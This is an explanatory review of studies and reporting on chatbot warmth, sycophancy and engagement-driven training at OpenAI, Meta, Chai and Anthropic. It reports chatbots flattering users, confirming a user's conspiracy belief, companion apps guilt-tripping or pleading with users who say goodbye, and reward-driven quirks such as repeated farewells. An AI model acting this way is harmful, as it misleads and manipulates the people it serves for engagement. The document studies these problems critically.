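People found the model most engaging at a warmth setting of 0.5, and a setting of 1 put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues also had an AI grader score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own would be at 0.28. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that current models may already offer close to the amount of validation users like best.

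Ratings for warmth may have fallen because people tired of the jokes, rather than because their standards had changed. But boredom cannot explain why ratings of the cold versions rose. Users of those versions may have learned to get more out of a formal assistant, or they may have come to expect formality and to judge the chatbot accordingly. The second explanation would mean that the chatbot had changed the standards by which they rated it, though only slightly, since the rise was less than 4 points out of 100.

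Daily ratings cannot separate these explanations, because each participant rated only one version and every conversation was different. A better test would use the questions Kirk and colleagues asked before the trial about people's ideal AI assistant, including how warm it should be and whether it should resemble a tool or a friend. They used the answers to divide participants into sceptics and enthusiasts. If a month with a warm chatbot changed people's answers more than a month with a cold one, that would be good evidence that their standards had changed.

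### What people came to want

Other measures moved in the warm versions' favour, or at least did not show the same decline. The table gives the difference between the warm and cold versions on scales from 0 to 100:

| What participants reported | Warm minus cold | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot was engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank |
| Chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change |
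| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Gap shrank |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Gap grew |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | No significant change after week 1 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at start and end |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 | Measured at end |

Kirk and colleagues' main sign of wanting was separation distress, their term for sadness at the end of each week's conversations. They treat it as a form of attachment, although researchers dispute whether that word suits relationships with chatbots. Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. Over the same weeks, people's sense of being understood fell, and it fell fastest with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in a good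 friendship or marriage, but the relationship normally deepens as it does.

Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and it occurred with the cold versions too. Some participants may have been sorry to reach the end of a paid study that 93% said they had enjoyed, though that would not explain why users of the warm versions were sadder. The researchers also asked more directly whether people wished they could talk to the chatbot between sessions, but combined the answers with those about acting on its advice. On this combined measure, the warm versions scored only 2.7 points higher.

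To measure behaviour as well, the researchers told participants at the end that they would shut down the chatbot's servers, and let them either leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye. Of those who had talked with it for a month, 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high as in the single-session study. The warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Some of them may have regretted it, since about 16% felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

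The 5.8-point difference in plans to seek AI companionship adjusts for people's answers at the start. It compares groups, so part of it could come from the cold versions putting people off. The single-session study makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because people who had talked with a chatbot for a month were more interested in AI companionship than those who had talked with one once. In that study, warmth had no significant effect on people's plans a month later, which suggests that the effect depends on repeated use.

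On average, users of all versions still saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. But the shift towards seeing it as a friend could affect their ratings, since a person might forgive a friend's vague answer or expect a friend to take their side in a quarrel. The trial did not test whether people who saw the chatbot as a friend judged its replies differently.

Participants answered questions about whether AI assistants in general are conscious or self-aware and whether they have feelings. Most still thought not, but those who used warm versions were less sure. A single session had no significant effect on these answers. People can change their beliefs about AI in general in this way without wanting anything different from a chatbot's replies.

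### People whose liking fell while their wanting rose

Kirk and colleagues also calculated a trend for each person, taking the ratings for engagingness and likeability as liking and sadness at parting as wanting:

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

The paper says that the 23% whose liking fell while their wanting rose showed signs of forming a dependency. That is a strong claim about people who talked to a chatbot for a few minutes a day and became somewhat sadder about stopping. The main analysis classifies people only by the direction of their two trends, so it treats a tiny change in ratings the same as a large one. The general rise in sadness during the last week would also have put many people in the groups with rising wanting.

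The 23% includes users of every version, so most of them would probably have shown this pattern without a warm chatbot. The paper estimates that one more person will fall into the group for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one, an increase of about 4 percentage points. Compared with cold conversations about policy, warm conversations about emotional subjects, which are closest to real AI companionship, added one person for every 11, or about 9 percentage points. For a product with millions of users, even the smaller increase would affect many people.

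### No gain in wellbeing

People's growing wish for more of the warm versions would be easier to welcome if they had been getting something valuable from them. Kirk and colleagues measured depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Users of the warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the margins of error are consistent only with small effects in either direction.

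People did feel better immediately after talking with a warm version than after talking with a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100. This benefit also faded over the month.

The subject of the conversations mattered slightly more. People who discussed their emotional lives ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Their emotional health was no worse than that of people in the single-session study, so the researchers suggest that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. Participants at first found emotional conversations more likeable and engaging than those about policy, but over the whole month they rated them 4.3 points less helpful. In this case, helpfulness ratings matched the health results better than enjoyment ratings did.

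### What different kinds of feedback would reward

The daily ratings in this trial favoured warmth less as the month went on. In a simple feedback loop the opposite would happen: a warm chatbot would make its users appreciate warmth more, and their ratings would then make the next version warmer still. A company that trained a chatbot on ratings of first conversations would overestimate how much people enjoy warmth after a month, because those users had not yet changed. Later ratings would correct some of that error, though they still favoured the warm versions by 4 points at the end of the trial.

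Feedback that measures how much users want the chatbot would have the opposite bias. Long use seems to increase people's interest in AI companionship, so a company that rewards a chatbot when users return could favour warmth more as those users gain experience. In the formal model's terms, a longer horizon reduces the reward for warmth if the score measures enjoyment, but may increase it if the score measures return visits. A company that judged the versions by helpfulness or wellbeing would have had no reason to prefer the warm ones.

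Kirk and colleagues suggest that this could become self-reinforcing, because the AI people use now may affect the AI they want later. Participants who felt sadder at parting were more likely to plan to seek companionship from AI. But those people may have been keener on AI companions from the start, and people don't always act on such plans. The researchers paid participants to come back each day, so attendance is weak evidence of how much they wanted to.

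A smaller trial gives some reason to doubt that most people would return. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Of the 65 people in each group who answered a follow-up four weeks after the trial ended, 22% had kept using Replika and 62% had kept playing the games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. Guingrich and Graziano cite an earlier study in which people's attraction to the chatbot Mitsuku fell over seven short conversations, much as enjoyment of the warm versions did.

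A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia had a similar result. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students either texted another student, texted a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. After the trial, students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine, followed by those with the chatbot. Texting the chatbot eased negative moods more than journaling did, and the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners. However, The Indian Express' *Can AI fix loneliness?* reports that loneliness fell by 9% among students who texted each other and by only 2% in the other two groups. A student who rated each conversation by how it felt could sincerely have praised a chatbot that did little for their loneliness.

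Neither trial shows how people behave when they seek out a companion chatbot themselves. Some of these users have grieved when a company changed or withdrew their companion. Kirk and colleagues studied a cross-section of British adults in short sessions on assigned topics, and their model was old and small compared with the best commercial chatbots. A more capable chatbot might hold people's interest for longer.

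### The trial by OpenAI and MIT

Earlier in 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a trial of the same length with ChatGPT (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). They asked 981 people to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

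None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on these measures whichever group they were in. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, as Guingrich and Graziano note, so it cannot show how four weeks of ChatGPT compares with four weeks of something else.

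OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (March 2025), a joint summary, reported several differences between the groups. It linked personal conversations to more loneliness, but also to less emotional dependence with moderate use. These findings deserve little weight because the later version of the paper found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

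Neither month-long trial found that a friendlier chatbot improves people's wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased attachment, while Fang and colleagues found that a more engaging voice had no significant effect on emotional dependence. Making a voice more engaging may be a weaker change than moving a model from cold to warm, and the two teams also asked different questions.

OpenAI also ran automated classifiers on nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found signs of emotional engagement in only a small minority of conversations. These conversations were concentrated among a small group of heavy voice users, who were also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. A change in this group could go unnoticed in ratings averaged across all users.

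### Longer studies of companionship and loneliness

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 people who were already using Character.AI, a platform where people talk with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after about a year. By then 108 had stopped using it. Among the 331 who continued to use chatbots, the number who described using them for companionship rose from 173 to 217.

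People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be using them a year later. They also confided in chatbots more and relied on them more for company, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they did so at the start. An increase in wanting would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if people who were going to become attached anyway used chatbots more from the beginning. In addition, nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey.

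Sustained use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues measured use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbot use reduced time with people or lonely people turned to chatbots. Another study surveyed 2,149 adults in four countries with the same questions four times over 12 months, which makes it easier to see which came first. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the results suggest that social use of chatbots may make lonely people lonelier.

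Researchers can also test cause and effect among existing users by taking AI away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, whose members also met more people in person. Their general wellbeing did not change significantly.

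Of these people, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so they were not mainly people with AI companions. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help while they weren't using it. A user could correctly rate every ChatGPT answer as helpful and still miss out on those conversations. People who had held an account for longer benefited more from stopping, but the benefit did not depend on how much time they normally spent with AI each day.

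Two weeks after the experiment, people in the 14-day group were still less lonely than the others and said they were using AI less. Usage data from participants who agreed to share it also suggested lower use, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm that they had cut down.

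## Ratings and return visits as training signals at OpenAI, Meta and Chai

Trials like these record what users tell researchers, while companies act on what users do in the companies' products. OpenAI, Meta and Chai have each described using ratings, continued conversations or return visits to shape a chatbot. Their accounts are the best evidence for the last of the four links, that users' approval steers training or helps decide which version a company releases.

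### ChatGPT's update of 25 April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The resulting model depends on how much weight the company gives each signal. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, upset this balance.

OpenAI later explained that the update combined several changes involving user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, OpenAI said, but it believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

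Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 3 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal carries 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal 10%, the candid reply wins by 7.5 to 6.3. If the main signal's share falls to 70%, the flattering reply wins by 6.9 to 6.5, even though the users' taste hasn't changed.

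The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and its other behaviour tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who judge a model by talking with it, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI favoured the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

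The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### The version called HH

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the article, engineers created many candidates for ChatGPT's April update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though Model Behavior, the team responsible for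 ChatGPT's tone, objected that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users too lavishly.

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, recalled that when OpenAI began tracking return visits in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. HH therefore did well on measures close to both liking and wanting, at least during the A/B test.

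Users began complaining as soon as everyone had the update. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. People in the test may have liked HH because compliments are pleasant the first few times and become irritating only when every idea gets one. Those who complained may also have been unusual, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users.

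Users disagreed about flattery, but an average of thumbs-up ratings conceals this. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of what people wrote online about ChatGPT, found that some no longer trusted it because it praised every position, so they could learn nothing about their own from its praise. Others defended the flattery, including a person who had supported people with severe depression and saw the validation as healing.

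The episode establishes the fourth link very clearly, because users' approval influenced both the training and the decision to release. But the chatbot seems to have pleased these users without changing their values. The A/B test compared two versions, and users' existing liking for praise would be enough to explain its result.

GG, the version that OpenAI restored, dated from late March and was also too flattering, as Altman acknowledged when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. People who tested HH in April could therefore have been using a flattering chatbot for weeks and grown used to it. Neither account compares users' ratings from before and after GG, so there is no evidence for this possibility.

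OpenAI had also relied on users' preferences before it added the thumbs signal. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day and the company trained GPT-4o on their choices. Employees called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. But the model was popular with users, so engineers kept using the method in later updates despite warnings from some staff.

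OpenAI said in its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that later ratings might correct some of the bias in early ones, but that return visits might make it worse.

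### Hearts at Meta

OpenAI added the thumbs signal along with other changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery it caused. At Meta, Han and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by training three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to users' heart reactions.

Users of Meta AI, the company's assistant, can press and hold on a reply to add a heart, and they do this for about 0.1% of replies. The researchers chose hearts over other signals partly because hearts were correlated with return visits. Giving hearts to a share of replies 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot will tend both to leave hearts and to return.

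Han and colleagues then trained a model on a million past replies to predict hearts. Because hearts are rare, they included extra replies with hearts, so that one reply in ten had one. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave a chatbot a lower score for rightly refusing a request, because people seldom give hearts to refusals.

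In training, all three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, as judged by models trained on the choices of paid annotators. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then assigned users at random to one of the versions, and collected at least a million prompts for each:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,100 | about 1,280 |
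| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Violations in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. The first figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from just above zero to nearly 19%. The second is much more certain, but it amounts to fewer than three extra hearts per 10,000 replies. Meta was adjusting the whole chatbot based on the reactions of very few people, or of people in very few of their moods.

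Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because scores of this kind have no natural zero. The loss is easier to judge using the formula behind preference models, under which a gap of 0.25 points means that an annotator would prefer the version without hearts about 56% of the time for a typical pair of replies. That loss is modest, but Han and colleagues still go too far when they claim in their introduction that helpfulness and safety held up while hearts rose by as much as 28%.

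The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, without getting longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The version with the larger weight also tended to end conversations, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Even the version with the smaller weight once answered a greeting by saying it had been nice to chat.

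The habit arose because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. Replies containing "bye" had therefore received hearts twice as often as the average reply. The prediction model learned this association, so training rewarded replies containing "bye". Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Other rewards can produce similar habits. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) describes how a reward for a "nerdy" personality favoured replies that mentioned goblins, and how the habit then spread to conversations in which nobody had chosen that personality.

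Meta's results can be explained without any change in the users. People already liked warm replies and left hearts when saying goodbye. Users who left a heart at the end may not even have liked that particular reply, since the heart could have been a thank-you for the whole conversation.

Hearts can also affect a chatbot that nobody has trained on them. Han and colleagues used their model to score ten earlier versions of the assistant, and its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the hearts users actually gave. They suggest using the model, alongside other checks, to stop the release of versions that users would like less. A company that did this would be using past users' tastes to help decide which versions future users can try.

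### Meta's second thoughts

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Researchers at Meta trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up ratings and whether a user would write back within ten minutes, among other things. They found several faults in these prediction models, and by March 2026 they had decided against using the predictions as a direct reward for this product.

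Users often gave a thumbs-up to the chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so the prediction model favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, and Nie and colleagues compare the resulting bias to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, drew a different mix of positive and negative ratings, so a prediction model could score a reply by the kind of conversation it came from. The model also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier. These are all problems with interpreting ratings, and they would exist even if the users never changed.

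Meta still used some signals from users. Its main reward came from paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were, but it also used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation to help choose which sample replies the next version would learn to imitate. The company then compared versions in seven-day A/B tests, measuring how regularly people used the characters and how much. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved engagement, and one raised the amount of use by 19.4%.

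Version 12 was the exception. A model trained to predict preferences in users' conversations scored its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but use by active users fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the prediction model overrated, and has since treated any predicted preference rate above 65% as a warning. This helps protect the company from a prediction model that misjudges what engages people, but not from the possibility that engagement itself is a poor guide to what is good for them.

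After nine months of such updates, the characters' users might have changed as well. Total engagement kept growing, but Nie and colleagues attribute part of the growth to new features such as image generation. In one experiment, training on conversations with the newest version increased use by 10.6% compared with training on older conversations. The researchers attribute this to a model learning best from situations close to its own current behaviour. Recent versions also helped form the expectations of the people in the recent conversations, and the experiment doesn't rule out that this contributed to the increase.

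Meta's figures include one sign of shifting preferences, though among annotators, not users. A preference model trained on choices made up to September 2024 matched about 73% of the annotators' choices from that period, but only 56% to 58% of those in three later batches. The annotators' standards may have drifted even though Meta kept their guidelines nearly constant, but the replies they compared had also changed, which could explain the drop just as well.

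### Conversation length and return visits at Chai

Chai Research makes an app in which people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In 2023, when the technology was much cruder, the company published an unusually frank account of how it made its chatbots more engaging. In that paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often.

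Chai's researchers drew on InstructGPT but replaced the contractors' rankings with data on users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything after it. In another, it counted unless the user pressed the button to request a different reply. They trained a small model on millions of examples to predict these labels. The chatbot, built on an open model called GPT-J and trained further on novels, then drafted four replies to each message and sent the one with the highest predicted score.

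This made conversations up to 70% longer. In a separate test over 30 days, the company assigned new users at random to a chatbot without a scoring model or to one of three with different scoring models:

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
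| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The scoring model that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back a month later. Conversation length and return visits are both "engagement", but a company that optimises for one may get less of the other. Length also depends on more than what the chatbot writes. When the researchers delayed its replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

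Star ratings were much less useful. The app asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum. A scoring model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. A company can learn little from such ratings about which of two acceptable replies is better, so it has a practical reason to look at users' behaviour instead.

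The advantage in return visits grew over the month, which is long enough for people to change. Irvine and colleagues note that the advantage would grow this way if better replies simply caused fewer people to give up each day. Growing attachment to the chatbot could also explain the growth. The researchers did not ask users what they thought of the chatbot or wanted from one, so the test shows only that more of them returned.

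Developers still select for return visits. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that looks for weaknesses in a chatbot's conversations with real users, writes several new sets of instructions for it, and tests them for about 48 hours. The system discards any set that does worse on tests of safety or sycophancy and adopts the one that brings the most users back the next day, provided it beats the current one. It then repeats the process. The tests would probably have caught something like HH, but they can screen out only the kinds of manipulation that their designers thought to test for. The same person can also take part in several rounds, bringing to each any habits and expectations formed in earlier ones.

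### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Users may also keep writing to a chatbot for reasons other than enjoyment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion apps do when someone tries to leave. In records from three chatbots, people said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in long ones. An app can therefore use a farewell as a warning that it is about to lose the user's attention.

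The researchers tested six apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers independently checked the replies to the goodbye for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that they would miss something. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Across the other five apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates of 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai.

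To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or go on chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines the averages from the two experiments:

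| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer, and the hint that Jessie had one more thing to say produced more than 14 times as many further messages as the neutral goodbye. Enjoyment did not explain any of these effects. The hint worked by making people curious, while anger led people to send more messages but did little to lengthen their stay. One participant told the chatbot that it was about to stop existing. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about three-quarters of the participants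 repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one offered to come back after 8 p.m.

Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the hint with a neutral goodbye after conversations of 5 or 15 minutes. The hint was equally effective after both, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on having time to develop a relationship. Participants who got the hint were more curious than those who got the neutral goodbye, but didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than they did.

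The manipulation did not please these users and, as far as the experiments can show, did not change them. People who read the exchanges recognised all five replies as manipulative, so their standards were intact. But a company that counts messages would not learn this. Chai's simplest label from 2023 marks a chatbot's clinging reply as engaging even if the user answers it angrily, and Meta's measure does the same if the answer comes within ten minutes. Training on continued conversation could therefore teach a companion chatbot never to accept a user's goodbye, just as training on hearts taught Meta's assistant to say goodbye too often.

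Asking users would have caught the cruder tactics, because participants who read the pleading reply or the one about grabbing an arm were much more inclined to quit the app. The hint prolonged conversations most and did not have this effect, so a company that monitored both engagement and complaints would still have a commercial reason to keep it.

De Freitas and colleagues could not tell what caused the apps' behaviour. It could have come from engagement training or from the developers' instructions. At several of the apps, the replies came from popular characters, some of which may have been designed to be possessive. Chai, the only one of the five companies known from its own paper to have optimised for continued conversation, had the lowest rate of the behaviour. The researchers also tested only short exchanges, with a language model playing the user. Lonely people who have talked with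 a companion for a year may get different replies and react to them differently.

### OpenAI after the rollback

Return visits may measure dependence, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to them because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is reasonable for someone who returns to fix a spreadsheet, and coming back the next day is a freer choice than staying in a chat after saying goodbye. However, HH also brought people back more often, and OpenAI withdrew it.

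OpenAI remained interested in such figures. In October 2025 Turley told employees that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, and shared a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman declared a "code red" over competition in early December. According to the Wall Street Journal, he referred in his memo to the kind of user signals that had made GPT-4o popular.

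After some users objected to losing GPT-4o, OpenAI said in 2026 that it had taken their preference for that model's warmth into account in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (Fortune 2026). But it also said that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI consulted more than 80 licensed mental-health experts on a new test of how its models handle distress, relationships and other personal difficulties. The test includes everyday situations in which a chatbot might agree too readily, a kind of behaviour that OpenAI's checks missed in April 2025.

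OpenAI also pays people to rate ChatGPT's replies. In September 2026, Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT* summarised an investigation by the technology site 404 Media, which had obtained OpenAI's instructions to these reviewers. They read requests from real users, work out what each person wanted, and score ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7. OpenAI instructs them to mark down excessive flattery and replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as a person with feelings and experiences. Google and Anthropic also have people review some users' conversations.

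This restores some of the separation between the person who asks and the person who judges. But reviewers may also use chatbots at home, and even with a written rule against flattery, each reviewer has to decide how much praise is excessive.

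## What users approved in 1.5 million Claude conversations

OpenAI and Meta tested which version of a chatbot users preferred, but neither reported checking whether the individual conversations that users liked were good for them. Sharma and colleagues tried to do this for Claude in *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026). Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic and two were affiliated with the University of Toronto. They estimated how often conversations with Claude could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, and compared how often users gave those conversations and others a thumbs-up.

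### Three kinds of distortion

The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Lacking money or freedom doesn't count in itself, since even a prisoner can see their situation clearly and act on their own values within it. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars after coming to rely on GPS, doesn't count either unless the person needs that skill to see, judge or act well.

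In the paper's forest example, a person knows that the forest matters and wants to protect it, but has little time and asks a chatbot to write their comment on the project. If the comment misstates their position, their action does not express their beliefs and values, even though those are intact.

Researchers can rarely tell what someone's real values are from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this to a doctor's potential to disempower a patient. The doctor controls the prescriptions and knows far more about the illness, but a good doctor doesn't use that position to disempower the patient.

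The potential is high for beliefs if Claude confirms doubtful claims, and for value judgments and actions if users let Claude make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. The man who argued with his sister would fall into the second category if he regularly asked Claude whether he was a good brother and accepted the answer.

The researchers counted distortion as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as the user acting on a false belief or later saying that they regretted sending a message Claude had written.

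### Classifying conversations that nobody reads

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Anthropic's own models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. For every remaining conversation, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated each kind of potential distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe, and looked for signs of actual distortion in the moderate and severe cases. It also described what Claude and the user had done. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without identifying anyone. The researchers worked from these summaries and the totals.

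The table combines figures from the paper with some from the summary that Anthropic published alongside it:

| What might be distorted | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

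In the cases involving beliefs, Claude agreed too readily more often than it made things up, which it seldom did. For example, it wrote "CONFIRMED" when a user took a technical glitch as proof of a conspiracy. Such conversations usually escalated as the user built on each confirmation. In the cases involving value judgments, Claude typically judged people it knew only from the user's account, and called partners toxic or narcissistic. In those involving actions, it wrote entire messages for users to send to a romantic interest, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait. Users generally asked for this help and rarely objected to what they got.

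These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues themselves say that the results give a broad picture rather than precise estimates. To check the classifier, one person labelled 50 conversations, giving 350 ratings in all. Opus 4.5 matched the human rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level of it 96% of the time. Even small errors matter when the thing being counted is rare. Opus 4.5 rated about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly gave this rating to just 1 in 200 of the others, nearly half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. Some cases were probably missed too, since in a separate test the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

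### What users gave a thumbs-up

Claude's users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which also shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Of the ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up.

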